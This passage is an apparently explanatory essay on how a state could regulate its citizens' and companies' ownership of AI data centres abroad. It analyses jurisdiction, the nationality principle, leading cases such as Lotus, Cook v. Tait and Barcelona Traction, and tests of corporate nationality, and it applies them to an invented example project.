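# How States Can Regulate Their Citizens' Ownership of AI Computing Facilities Abroad

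## What the rule is and what it would regulate

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models on specialised chips, often tens of thousands of them in one building. These chips and the data centres that hold them are called AI compute. A government can regulate AI compute inside its borders as it regulates factories or power stations. It could also regulate the compute that its citizens and companies own or pay for in other countries. Such a rule might forbid this ownership, require a licence for it, tax it, or only require owners to report it. As of early December 2026, no country appeared to have a general rule of this kind, though some narrower laws come close.

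Such a rule would apply because of the owner's nationality, unlike existing laws that affect data centres abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia uses American chips and rents them to a Chinese company, Malaysia can regulate it because it is on Malaysian soil. The United States can regulate it because of where the chips came from or who the customer is, and in November 2026 it announced rules of both kinds. The Straits Times' *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs* reports that companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil need an American licence to buy advanced AI chips from American manufacturers, and that data centres anywhere that already lease significant compute to Chinese firms need a separate licence to continue. A rule based purely on ownership would ignore the origin of the chips and the identity of the customer. It would bind an American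 owner of the Malaysian site even if the chips were Chinese and every customer was Malaysian, and it would stop applying once the American sold the site to a non-American.

Even the harshest critics of data centres in Congress have proposed restricting hardware exports rather than Americans' ownership of data centres abroad. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes safety, labour and environmental laws. It would also ban the export of computing hardware for AI data centres in countries without comparable laws. An American company could still own a data centre in such a country if it found hardware that American export law does not cover. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security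 Scrutiny* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a growing collection of investment, data, export and supply-chain measures, with no single framework for data centres.

### Three powers of a state

Lawyers call a state's authority over people and things its jurisdiction, and they divide it into three powers. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) takes its definitions of these powers from the Restatement (Fourth), a summary of American foreign-relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to them, chiefly through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel people to comply.

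Suppose that Anna, a citizen of state A, buys a small data centre in state B. State A's parliament then forbids its citizens to own data centres abroad (prescribing), and the law covers Anna although her property is in B. She keeps the data centre, so a court in A fines her (adjudicating). When she does not pay, officials take the money from her bank account in A (enforcing). A may not send those officials to B to padlock the building, or even to count the chips, unless B agrees. The International Law Commission (2006), the United Nations body that studies and drafts international law, treats this limit as the general rule. It adds that a state can validly adjudicate or enforce a law only if it had the power to prescribe it. If A had no right to make law about Anna's foreign property, the fine would be unlawful too, even though A collected it at home.

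Nationality can be the basis for that right. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* (1987) lets a state make law for the "activities, interests, status, or relations" of its nationals abroad, if doing so is reasonable. The word "interests" matters here because a shareholder in a foreign data centre may do nothing in the host country.

So a state can make rules that apply far beyond its borders, but it can mostly enforce them only within those borders. A rule on foreign compute is effective to the extent that the owner has something to lose at home. An American bank has a great deal to lose, while a shell company whose only asset is in another country has very little.

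### What "owning compute" covers

A large data centre can involve half a dozen parties. An August 2026 New Republic article about moving data centres abroad distinguishes hyperscalers, which own the building and the computing inside it, from co-locators such as Equinix and Digital Realty, which lease out only the building. In a co-location site, the chips belong to a tenant or to someone behind the tenant. The tenant may use the chips itself or rent them to others. Firms whose main business is renting out AI chips are called neoclouds. An operator, which may be any of these companies or a contractor, keeps the machines running and controls access to them.

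The parties are often different firms even in a purely American project. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), an analysis of satellite images, lists a 461-megawatt site in Michigan that Related Digital is developing for Oracle and OpenAI, and a 720-megawatt campus in West Virginia that Nscale is building for Anthropic. Anthropic could depend entirely on that campus without owning any of its buildings or chips. An AI company that contracts for a site's whole output for ten years decides what the chips compute, even though it holds no shares and no title.

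Shareholders and lenders are less directly involved. Bain Capital, an American investment firm, backs Bridge Data Centres, whose Malaysian facilities serve ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The Straits Times reported that Bridge was seeking a US$6.6 billion loan when the November chip rules came out, and that some lenders held off while they made further checks. One bank dropped a smaller Malaysian loan. A lender owns nothing unless the borrower defaults, but these banks reacted within about a week of the announcement, before anyone had enforced the rules. That makes finance an attractive way for a home state to apply pressure.

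Richardson, Yi and Nie (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, focus instead on the operator. They reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States and asked how often the operator's nationality could bring a project under foreign legal authority. They argue that export controls work best before chips leave the country, whereas the operator's home government can still regulate chips installed abroad years ago.

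A statute has to specify which of these parties it regulates and what counts as one data centre. It could borrow the definition in Sanders's bill, which groups connected sites that one entity, or entities under common control, own or operate. The bill covers the group if companies use it to develop or run AI models "at scale", or if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or very dense server racks (20 kilowatts or more each). The House version would also require reports on all the financial vehicles involved in a data centre's operations, according to Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office. That requirement would reach the lenders and shareholders whom a definition based on buildings and machines leaves out.

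### Measuring compute, and an example project

Without a size threshold, a rule on foreign compute would apply even to a citizen who owns a single server abroad. Lawmakers can measure size in two ways.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total number in a training run measures the run's size. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill of September 2026, would pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. FLOP measure how the machines were used, which a landlord or a bank may have no way of knowing.

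Total processing performance, or TPP, is a rating of the chip itself that American export rules use. It is the chip's top speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A buyer can calculate this from the data sheet before installing the chip.

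Now consider an invented data centre, the example project:

- An operating company in host state B owns 50,000 chips of the H100 class.
- A holding company in state C owns 60% of the operating company, and B's sovereign fund (the state's own investment fund) owns the other 40%.
- An American firm owns 55% of the holding company.
- An American bank lends 70% of the cost of the building.

Whether this data centre counts as American depends on the measure used. Multiplying the stakes gives the American firm 55% of 60%, or 33%, which is less than the sovereign fund has. But if a simple majority decides at each level, the American firm controls the holding company and, through it, the operating company. The data centre might not exist without the bank, which has no stake or vote.

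The project is not huge by 2026 standards. With servers and cooling, it might draw 70 megawatts, about a tenth as much as the West Virginia campus. But it is big enough to matter, because the 50,000 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, would together perform 10^25 operations in about six days.

### The 2026 moratoria and the offshoring argument

The idea of regulating American owners' data centres abroad became more practically relevant in 2026, when American states and towns began to stop data centres at home. In July Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale sites. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott of Texas announced a pause until regulators had audited the state's data centres. By then at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, usually to gain time to write standards, according to *Coming to a county near you*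 (Aton, 2026). By November there were more than 500 moratoria, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers*. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) estimates that, after that month's elections, governors who favoured pauses were set to run states with 41% of the country's planned capacity.

According to the offshoring argument, companies will respond to such limits by building elsewhere. The New Republic compared this with the assembly plants that American manufacturers set up along the Mexican border from the 1960s, and suggested that companies would go to Latin America, citing its cheap land, plentiful renewable power and business-friendly governments. Installed capacity in Mexico had already grown by 142% between 2024 and 2026. After the elections, Sunnucks added in *Data center diaspora*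 that Alphabet had announced a $15 billion data centre push in Malaysia the day after the vote, and that Anthropic's filing for its share offering mentioned looking abroad to "reduce concentration risks". The timing of Alphabet's announcement is weak evidence, because a $15 billion investment can't be planned in a day. One of Sunnucks's interviewees also called the trend "diversification, not an exodus".

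The construction figures also give the argument little support so far. Cleanview found that developers started 28% less capacity in the third quarter of 2026 than in the record second quarter, but October was the second-biggest month on record for new starts. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts 121 gigawatts of new American capacity in 2027–2030 and expects a renewed pause in Texas to delay about 3 of them. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reported in October on an audit by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which examined 21 gigawatts of projects in moratorium areas outside the Texas pause and judged that only 2.3 would probably be late. The alarming percentages are higher because they include every planned project in a state that might pause, even those a pause would not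 affect. Rystad estimates that only 16% of the capacity it expects still needs approval.

Some foreign countries are also reluctant to take the overflow. Norway has cheap hydropower and a cool climate, but Rystad Energy's *Norway Hits the Brakes on Its Data Center Boom* reports that the national grid operator stopped granting new reservations to data centres on 9 November, with a queue of requests larger than the country's peak demand.

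### Three aims, and a doubt about each

One aim of an ownership rule would be to stop limits at home from pushing facilities abroad. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, expresses a version of this aim when it presents the bill's export ban as a way to stop a global race in dangerous AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, likewise pairs a domestic prohibition with export controls and international agreements. The main doubt is whether enough compute would move abroad to justify the rule, and the figures above suggest that at present it would not.

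Those figures describe local pauses, however, which leave the rest of the country open. One consultant whom Sunnucks interviewed expects companies to try friendlier states, federal land and campuses with their own power before they go abroad, and thinks that training is more likely to move than services that answer American users. A national limit on training would remove those domestic options. The example project could then complete in six days a training run that the law forbade in Ohio, and nobody can infer from county moratoria how many companies would train abroad. The case for an ownership rule is therefore much stronger as a companion to a federal safety limit than as a response to the moratoria of 2026.

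Another aim is to deny adversaries access to advanced compute. Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, lists keeping China away from American and allied compute among its main objectives. The November chip rules serve the same purpose. Chinese firms that could not import the best chips had turned to leasing them in South-east Asia (The Straits Times, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). Egan worries that too much restriction alienates allies and encourages supply chains that exclude America. Host states also have much at stake. In Malaysia, data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, and the United States was the largest foreign investor.

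The owner's nationality is also a poor guide to the customer's. Bridge, Digital Halo and Aolani, three of the borrowers whose loans stalled in November, all had Chinese clients. Bridge has an American investor, Digital Halo has a Swiss one, and Aolani is a Singapore company. An American ownership rule would cover Bridge but not the other two, unless American banks were among their lenders. Rules on chips and customers fit this aim better.

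The remaining aim is to keep the industry, its investment and its strategic weight at home. President Trump took up this aim on 20 November 2026, when he said that he would block American companies from building data centres overseas or put a "tremendous tax" on them (Bragg, 2026, *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*). Bragg's colleague Ina Fried objected in the same article that many foreign sites are not built in place of domestic ones. Companies build them to answer nearby users quickly, to keep a service running when another site fails, and to obey laws that require them to process data in a particular country. Under a ban, companies would lose some of those customers, and the data centres would not be built at home instead.

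It would also conflict with Egan's recommended strategy for containing China. She wants the most advanced training to stay in the United States and its closest allies, but she wants American companies to supply ordinary compute to as many other countries as possible so that Chinese companies do not supply it.

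## Why a state may make law for its nationals abroad

Under the nationality principle, international law lets a state make law for its nationals wherever they are. *Extraterritoriality's Empire* (Criddle 2024) quotes the current American statement of the principle from the Restatement (Fourth), under which a state may regulate "the conduct, interests, status, and relations of its nationals outside its territory". Emer de Vattel, a Swiss jurist, wrote in 1758 that a state's law followed its nationals abroad. Joseph Story, a justice of the U.S. Supreme Court, agreed in 1834 that a nation could bind its subjects anywhere, but added that other nations had no duty to help.

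In Story's day, a state could regulate only its territory and its nationals, with a few exceptions such as piracy. The Restatement (Fourth) now recognises six bases for making law. The table applies each to the example project.

| Basis | What a state may regulate | Who could use it for the example project |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Persons, property and conduct inside its borders | Host state B, for the whole site |
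| Effects | Conduct abroad that has a substantial effect inside its borders | A state that suffers serious damage from a model trained there |
| Nationality | Its nationals' conduct and interests abroad | The United States, for the American firm and the American bank |
| Nationality of the victim | Conduct abroad that harms its nationals | A state whose citizens the site's users defraud |
| Protection of the state | Foreigners' conduct abroad directed against its security or other fundamental interests | A state that the site's users attack |
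| Universal | Offences such as genocide, piracy and torture, whoever commits them | Nobody, because owning computers is not such an offence |

Jurisdiction based on the owner's nationality doesn't depend on what anyone does with the chips, unlike jurisdiction based on effects, protection of the state or the nationality of the victim. The United States could therefore regulate the American firm's stake on the day the firm bought it, before anyone had used the chips.

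The general test underlying the six bases in the Restatement (Fourth) is whether there is a "genuine connection" between the state and the subject of the regulation. The result can depend on what that subject is. If Congress orders the American firm to report or sell its stake, it is regulating an American firm, and the connection is clear. If Congress instead orders the operating company in B to switch off its chips, it is regulating a foreign company in a foreign country, and the American link is a 33% economic interest held through another foreign company.

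The Restatement (Third) presented reasonableness as a requirement of international law. The Restatement (Fourth) treats restraint towards other states mainly as comity, or voluntary courtesy. On the newer view, B could ask the United States to consider B's interests but would have trouble showing that it had a legal duty to do so.

### The Lotus judgment

On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish coal ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas near Mytilene, killing eight Turks. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the police arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch. A Turkish court convicted him of manslaughter and sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France objected that Turkey had no right to try him. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice (1927), the forerunner of the International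 Court of Justice, and the court decided for Turkey.

France had argued that Turkey must point to a rule permitting the prosecution. The judges held that a state needs such a rule only to enforce its laws on another state's territory. They found no general ban on a state applying its laws, from its own territory, to "persons, property and acts" elsewhere, so a state may do this unless a specific rule forbids it.

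Criddle regards this as an open invitation to legal imperialism. A state that regulates only its own nationals doesn't need so much freedom, though. The judges also considered the stricter theory, under which criminal law stops at the border except where international law makes an exception, and they gave jurisdiction over nationals as an example of an exception. Turkey had the harder case because Demons was French. (It also had another argument, which the judges accepted: the collision took effect on a Turkish ship, which counted as Turkish territory.)

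### Three American cases

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cook v. Tait* (1924), an American living in Mexico City sued to recover income tax he had paid. According to the Maryland District Court's trial ruling, *Cook v. Tait* (1923), he had lived in Mexico since 1890 and all his income came from property there. He argued that Congress could tax him only if both he and the property were in the United States.

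The justices rejected this. They had already upheld a tax on a foreign-built yacht that an American kept and used abroad, although that owner lived in the United States. They reasoned that government by its nature benefits the citizen and his property wherever they are. The power to tax therefore rests on the relation between citizen and state, regardless of where the citizen lives or where the property is.

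Harry Blackmer moved to Paris in 1924 and remained an American citizen. According to *Blackmer v. United States* (1931), the D.C. Circuit's ruling on his first appeal, prosecutors wanted him as a witness at the trial of Harry Sinclair and Albert Fall for conspiring to defraud the United States. A 1926 statute allowed American consuls to serve subpoenas on citizens abroad. Blackmer received two in France and ignored both. A court in Washington fined him $30,000 for each, payable from property it had seized in the United States.

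In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the fines. Blackmer still owed allegiance to the United States, so the laws Congress had made for citizens abroad bound him. The consul had not infringed any French right, since he had only delivered a message. Under the *Lotus* rule, the consul would have needed France's permission to force Blackmer onto a ship.

The last case is *Skiriotes v. Florida* (1941). Florida banned diving equipment in its sponge fishery, and in 1938 Lambiris Skiriotes used some about six nautical miles offshore. He argued that Florida's law reached only three miles out, not the nine that the state claimed. The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide where Florida's waters ended. It held that the state could forbid its own citizens to dive this way even outside its waters, because it had a legitimate interest in the fishery and the ban did not conflict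 with any act of Congress.

The justices assumed that Skiriotes, a diver from Tarpon Springs, was a Florida citizen because he had lived in the state for years and never denied being one. *Jurisdiction over the littoral bed of the sea*, a commentary on the case, objected that the record contained no positive proof of his citizenship. The assumption was probably harmless in his case, but a similar one would be much less safe for a data centre owned by companies in three countries.

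A host state may give these rulings limited weight, because they are an American court's views of American power. In both *Blackmer* and *Skiriotes* the justices said that a citizen's duties to his own government raise no question of international law, which is incomplete when the citizen's property is in another country. But *Skiriotes* also included a qualification, that the United States may govern its citizens abroad "when the rights of other nations or their nationals are not infringed". Skiriotes dived in water that no other state governed, whereas the example project is in B's territory.

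Other states' own use of the principle is better evidence that they accept it. Criddle describes nationality-based laws as common around the world. Japan's Penal Code, for instance, applies more than a dozen offences, including homicide, robbery and kidnapping, to Japanese citizens abroad.

### Why two states can both have a valid claim

The *Lotus* judges had good reason to treat making law differently from enforcing it. When Congress passes a law about an American's stake in the example project, B's police, courts and ministries carry on as before. But if American marshals entered the site to remove the chips, they would be doing the work of B's government in B's territory, and keeping others from doing that work is a large part of being an independent state.

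The power to make law is not exclusive in the same way, so several states can claim to regulate one facility. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, the territorial state may regulate "interests in things" within its borders, and the home state may regulate its nationals' interests abroad. If an American owned the example project's building directly, both rules would cover that interest. Criddle cites an argument by Roger O'Keefe, another international lawyer, that customary international law now permits such overlaps without ranking one state's claim above the other's.

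Overlapping jurisdiction is normal for data centres. In Richardson and colleagues' data, American companies operated 18% of the projects outside the United States, but those projects accounted for 48% of the investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the shares were 27% and 56%. These figures are rough because the researchers stopped collecting data in 2024 and could not identify the operators of projects worth 36% of the total. They also caution that a legal claim does not guarantee control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments.

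It may be impossible to obey two valid laws at once. In *Cook*, the American government's lawyers argued that a resident foreigner who obeys his home state does not undermine the state where he lives, unless the two states' orders conflict. A host state can create such a conflict on purpose by passing a blocking law.

### The argument from allegiance

*Cook* and *Blackmer* establish that American courts will uphold these laws. Their justification for them is a bargain between citizen and state, which runs roughly as follows:

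1. A state protects its citizens and their property, at home and abroad.
2. People who receive a state's protection owe it obedience.
3. The protection follows citizens abroad, so the duty to obey follows them too.
4. The state may therefore make law for what its citizens do and own abroad.

The first premise has some substance for the owner of a data centre, because the owner's government could take up the claim if B confiscated the site. But the citizen need not have received any actual protection. Isaac Brock Society (2013), a campaign blog, quotes a court ruling on a man whom the American government had certified as no longer a citizen and later tried to tax for the same period. He argued that he owed no tax because the government had owed him no protection in those years. The court replied with the remark from *Cook* that government by its very nature benefits the citizen. The law therefore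 presumes the benefit, and a citizen can't avoid the tax by showing that he received none.

The second premise supports a tax better than it supports a ban on ownership. Protection costs money, and it seems fair to charge the people who enjoy it, which is enough to justify the tax in *Cook*. But somebody who pays for a service does not usually have to let the provider choose their investments. Justifying a ban on owning 50,000 chips therefore requires a further premise, such as that citizens make the law together and so remain bound by it when they travel.

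Suppose that Anna, the citizen of state A who bought a small data centre in B, was born in B to a parent from A and has never been to A. A has given her a passport and the promise of a consul's help, so under the bargain theory she owes it very little obedience. The idea of shared lawmaking gives A a stronger claim, but only if Anna can take part. Criddle accepts laws for expatriates on the condition that they have full political rights at home. If A doesn't let citizens like Anna vote, neither theory gives it much claim to her obedience, although her nationality alone still satisfies the legal rule.

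If Anna is also a citizen of B, both states protect her, so on the bargain theory she owes obedience to both, and the theory provides no way to rank them. Chander (2001), in *Diaspora Bonds*, argues that the law should accommodate such double loyalties by letting people abroad live under the laws of both homeland and host. Anna can do that if A wants an annual report on the data centre and B wants a building permit, but not if A orders her to close it and B orders her to keep it open. B could then enforce its order more easily, since Anna and her machines are both there, but her allegiance gives B no stronger right than A to command her.

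Arguments from loyalty or gratitude fit companies poorly, because nobody expects a corporation to feel either. *Skiriotes* drew on an earlier case about two Delaware companies whose ships collided at sea. Delaware could govern their liabilities to each other partly because they existed "only by virtue of" its laws. Incorporation is a stronger basis for regulating companies, but it covers only those formed under the home state's law.

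### Intrusion on the host, and unequal burdens

Criddle's main argument is against most laws of this type. He holds that every people has a right under international law to choose the laws that govern it in its own territory. In his view, a foreign state violates that right when it legislates for that people without its consent, even if the state means well and never enforces the law. A government in B might use this argument against an American ownership rule, saying that its people chose to welcome the data centre and Congress wants to overrule them.

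But Criddle exempts laws that a state makes for its own nationals. A people may choose its own laws, but it has no exclusive right to choose the laws that govern foreigners, even foreigners inside its borders. The United States is not ruling B's people when it punishes an American under its Foreign Corrupt Practices Act for bribing an official in B, or when it forbids an American to own chips there. Criddle also concedes that international lawyers have not yet accepted self-determination as a limit on extraterritorial law, so B would be relying on a new theory that, by his account, doesn't help it.

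However, the exemption covers only the nationals. Criddle's objection would apply in full to an order addressed to the operating company, B's sovereign fund or the site's local customers. A lawful order to the American firm could still hurt B badly if no other investor came forward. But Criddle's test concerns whom the law binds rather than whom it affects, so B's complaint about lost investment would be more a diplomatic matter than a legal one.

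The other objection is that the rule treats owners unfairly. If non-Americans hold the other 45% of the holding company, they may keep their shares while the American firm must sell, although the chips and the risks are identical. Blackmer similarly complained that the statute hurt only absent witnesses who had property in the United States to seize. The justices answered that he was liable because he had disobeyed, not because he owned property. An American owner would get a similar reply. The owners are treated differently because they are nationals of different states, just as Cook's Mexican neighbours paid no American income tax on their houses.

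That reply is legally sufficient, but it doesn't answer the practical version of the complaint, which is that the home state has burdened its own firm while the chips keep running for everyone else.

### Is owning covered as firmly as acting?

Most laws that apply to citizens abroad regulate acts, such as killing, bribing or diving for sponges. The word "interests" extends the nationality principle to passive investors, and the *Lotus* judges also spoke of property as well as acts.

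The case law supports taxes and reporting duties more clearly than bans. *Cook* is strong authority for taxing a citizen on property abroad, so it would support the tax President Trump threatened in November on Americans who build data centres overseas. A duty to report such property burdens the owner less than a tax and should be at least as safe legally. Bans differ more from the decided cases. Blackmer was punished for failing to appear in court and Skiriotes for diving with forbidden equipment, and neither had to give up anything he owned abroad.

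I doubt that this gap matters much in practice, because a legislature can usually describe ownership as a series of acts. Buying shares, lending money, voting at a shareholders' meeting and renewing a lease are all conduct. Some of these acts happen in the home state, which can then also regulate them on the basis of territory. If the American bank approves its loan in New York, for example, Congress hardly needs the nationality principle to regulate the loan. An owner who bought before the law existed and has done nothing since is the hardest to reach this way. To ban that owner's holding, the law must either rely on the word "interests" alone or create a new duty to act, such as a duty to sell by a certain date.

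## Who counts as a national when companies own the computers

Before a home state can regulate its nationals' data centres abroad, it has to decide who its nationals are. For a person, a passport usually settles this, but the owner of a large data centre is almost always a company, often one owned by other companies. States have several ways of deciding which companies count as their nationals.

### Citizens, dual nationals and residents

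International law lets each state decide who its citizens are. The best-known limit on this comes from the International Court of Justice's *Nottebohm Case* (1955). Friedrich Nottebohm was a German who had lived and done business in Guatemala since 1905. In October 1939, a month after Germany invaded Poland, he visited his brother in Liechtenstein and applied for citizenship there. He asked Liechtenstein to waive its usual three-year residence requirement, agreed to pay 37,500 Swiss francs and a yearly tax, and took the oath of allegiance eleven days after applying. By early 1940 he was back in Guatemala with a passport from a neutral country. In 1943 he was still removed from Guatemala under wartime measures. Guatemala expropriated his property, and Liechtenstein sued on his behalf.

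The judges dismissed the claim by eleven votes to three. They described nationality as a legal bond that rests on "a genuine connection of existence, interests and sentiments" and found no such connection between Nottebohm and Liechtenstein.

The judges decided only whether Guatemala had to accept Liechtenstein's claim, and said their answer did not extend to other states or other purposes. They did not rule that citizenship without a genuine link is void. They left Nottebohm's status under Liechtenstein's own law alone, and remarked that nationality serves above all to fix a person's rights and duties under that law. The judgment would therefore not have stopped Liechtenstein from taxing his plantations or forbidding him to own them. Likewise, a citizen who owns a data centre abroad can't escape a rule of his home state by showing that he has hardly ever been there.

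Even the narrow ruling is controversial. Judge Klaestad, who dissented, doubted that international law required a real link. He also pointed out that Nottebohm had been living in Liechtenstein for three years when Guatemala expropriated some of his property in 1949. Spiro (2019), in *Nottebohm and ‘Genuine Link’*, calls the doctrine a "jurisprudential illusion".

The judges also discussed dual nationals. Arbitrators who have to choose between a person's two nationalities prefer the "real and effective" one, and look at where the person lives, works and has family. The two states themselves do not have to apply this test. Each can go on treating the person as its own national, and a statute can settle the question for its own purposes. For example, under the American outbound investment rule, which the Treasury Department (2024) issued to restrict some investments in Chinese technology, a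 Chinese citizen who is also an American citizen or permanent resident counts as American and not as Chinese.

The rule, known as Part 850 after its place in the federal regulations, applies to every "U.S. person". The term covers American citizens, permanent residents, entities organised under American law (with their foreign branches) and anyone who is in the United States. The last group can include a French investor who approves a purchase while visiting Chicago, because the United States can regulate people on its territory.

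Permanent residents are a harder case. While they are in the country, the state can regulate them because they are on its territory. But a US permanent resident who buys a data centre during a year in Singapore is neither a US national nor in the United States. The United States would have to argue that her residence is itself a genuine connection, which seems less reasonable if she has kept only her green card than if she has also kept her home there.

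### Why a company is not its shareholders

In the example project, the operating company owns the chips, and the American firm only owns shares in that company's main shareholder. Legally, each company is a separate person with its own property, debts and nationality. So if Congress banned Americans from owning more than 10,000 AI chips abroad, the American firm could argue that it owned none.

The International Court of Justice also decided the leading case on this separation, *Barcelona Traction* (1970). The corporate structure was much like the example project's. Barcelona Traction was a holding company formed in Toronto in 1911, and its subsidiaries supplied most of Catalonia's electricity. In 1948 a Spanish court declared it bankrupt, and by 1952 a new Spanish company had acquired the whole business. Canada protested for several years and then gave up. Belgium sued Spain because, by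 its count, Belgians owned 88% of the shares.

The court rejected Belgium's claim by fifteen votes to one. Under the traditional rule, as the International Court of Justice put it, the right to protect a company belongs to the state under whose law the company was formed and in which it has its registered office. That was Canada. Belgium could not take Canada's place, even if nearly all the money lost was Belgian. The judges also refused to carry *Nottebohm* over to companies, since no test of "genuine connection" for companies had won general acceptance. (They did observe that Barcelona Traction had real ties to Canada, where it had kept its accounts and share registers for more than fifty years.)

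The case was about diplomatic protection, a state's right to take up an injured national's claim against another state. It did not decide which states may regulate. Belgium could have taxed the Belgian company that held most of the shares, or ordered it to sell them, without claiming that Barcelona Traction was Belgian.

In the example project, if Congress addressed an order to the operating company, host state B could cite the case, by analogy, to argue that the company is B's national and not America's. The argument would not help the American firm, which is American under any test.

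The judges accepted that the law sometimes ignores the separation between a company and its owners, or "lifts the corporate veil", for instance to stop people from using a company to evade their legal obligations. They also discussed wartime laws under which states had looked through companies to find enemy owners, but they treated these as economic warfare and warned against drawing analogies from them. Their reasoning gives a home state decent support for looking through a shell company that an American set up to evade its rule, but much less for treating every American-owned company as American.

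### Four tests of a company's nationality

*Place of incorporation* is the easiest test to apply, because anyone can look up where a company is registered. Under the definition of U.S. person, a Delaware company is American even if all its shareholders live in Dubai. Its weakness is that founders can register a company almost anywhere. In the example project, incorporation alone would count the American firm and the American bank as American, but none of the entities below them.

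Under a *headquarters* test, a company belongs to the state from which its managers run it. Part 850 uses this as one way to identify Chinese companies, and defines a principal place of business as the main location where management directs the entity's activities. If the holding company's directors all work in Texas, the company is American under this test even though it is registered in state C, but the directors can move. In October 2026, the Treasury Department proposed new outbound rules that would also count the place where a company's main business activities occur, according to the National Law Review (2026). That addition may help to identify Chinese companies, but it would defeat the purpose of an ownership rule for compute. A data centre's main activity occurs where its machines are, so nearly every data centre would become a national of its host state.

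*Majority ownership* is the test that best matches the purpose of an ownership rule, but owners can be hard to identify. According to Belgium, the largest shareholder in Barcelona Traction held about 350,000 of its shares in bearer form, which belong to whoever has the certificates, and American nominees held others in their own names. More than twenty years after the bankruptcy, Spain still denied that anyone had proved who the real owners were.

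Whether an ownership test requires 50% or more than 50% also matters. Under Part 850, a foreign company counts as American-controlled only if an American parent holds more than 50% of it, but it counts as Chinese if Chinese owners together hold at least 50%. A fifty-fifty joint venture between an American and a Chinese firm is therefore normally Chinese under the rule without being American-controlled. The difference is sensible because parents are expected to restrain their subsidiaries, and a firm with exactly half the votes may be unable to.

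States also have to decide whether to add up the stakes of unrelated owners. If two American firms each held 30% of the holding company, neither would be its parent. American sanctions on Venezuela, however, block a company if blocked persons together own 50% or more of it, according to the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). A compute rule on that model would combine the two firms' stakes, for a total of 60%.

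*Actual control* is the hardest test to avoid by adjusting ownership percentages. U.S. rules on foreign takeovers of American companies use it, and the definition of *Control* in the eCFR includes power that comes from a "dominant minority" of the votes, whether or not anyone has exercised it. A firm with 35% of the votes may therefore not know whether it is dominant until an official decides. Congress has nonetheless adopted a version of this test for Chinese-linked targets. JD Supra's *FY 2026 NDAA Includes New Statutory Framework for Outbound Investment Restrictions* reports that the COINS Act of 2025, the newer outbound investment law, covers foreign persons "subject to the direction or control" of certain Chinese-linked entities. For Americans' foreign subsidiaries, the rules proposed in October still depend on whether a U.S. person is the parent.

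American chip export rules combine two of these tests: they consider where a buyer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, has its headquarters. A Malaysian data centre company counts as Chinese under these rules if its ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing, wherever the Malaysian company was formed.

### Regulating the subsidiary or its parent

Once a statute has identified a foreign subsidiary as American-owned, it can either bind the subsidiary itself or make the American parent responsible for it.

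The American sanctions on Cuba bind foreign subsidiaries because they apply to every "person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", a term that includes a company organised anywhere if Americans own or control it. *"Control" of an Entity by Irregular Means*, a commentary on sanctions law, gives this definition as an example of ownership or control that has legal consequences for a foreign entity. If a ban on foreign compute used the same definition, the operating company in B would break American law by running its own chips, and its managers, who might all be citizens of B, would have to choose which government to obey. American claims over foreign subsidiaries led to the Fruehauf dispute in France and the Sensor dispute in the Netherlands.

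Under Part 850, a company organised abroad is a controlled foreign entity if its parent is a U.S. person. The parent must "take all reasonable steps to prohibit and prevent" any transaction by that entity that would be illegal for a U.S. person. To judge whether the steps were reasonable, the Treasury Department considers factors such as compliance agreements, staff training, audits and whether the parent used its votes. Congress has since written controlled foreign entities into the COINS Act, which requires U.S. persons to report certain transactions by those entities as well as their own, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

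A rule on Iran in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) combines the two methods. The prohibition applies to the foreign subsidiary, but if the subsidiary breaks it, the American owner is liable for the civil penalty.

Suppose Congress bans the example project, and B's sovereign fund can veto a shutdown under the shareholders' agreement. The American firm votes to switch off the chips, but the fund blocks it. Under a rule like Part 850, the American firm has probably complied, even though the chips keep running. Under a rule like the one on Iran, it would still face the penalty, so its only safe option would be to sell its stake.

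A duty on the parent seems the better model for compute, because it binds an American and leaves B's company to B's law. But the duty can only require what the parent has the power to do. The Treasury Department also seems to have thought the duty was legally vulnerable. Part 850 has a clause that keeps the rest of the rule in force if a court strikes down a part, and the department's first example of a part that might be struck down was the parent's responsibility for its controlled foreign entities.

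### Working out who owns the example project

By simple multiplication, the American firm's share of the operating company is 33%. The tier rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled foreign entity* (2024) give a different answer (assuming here that each share carries one vote):

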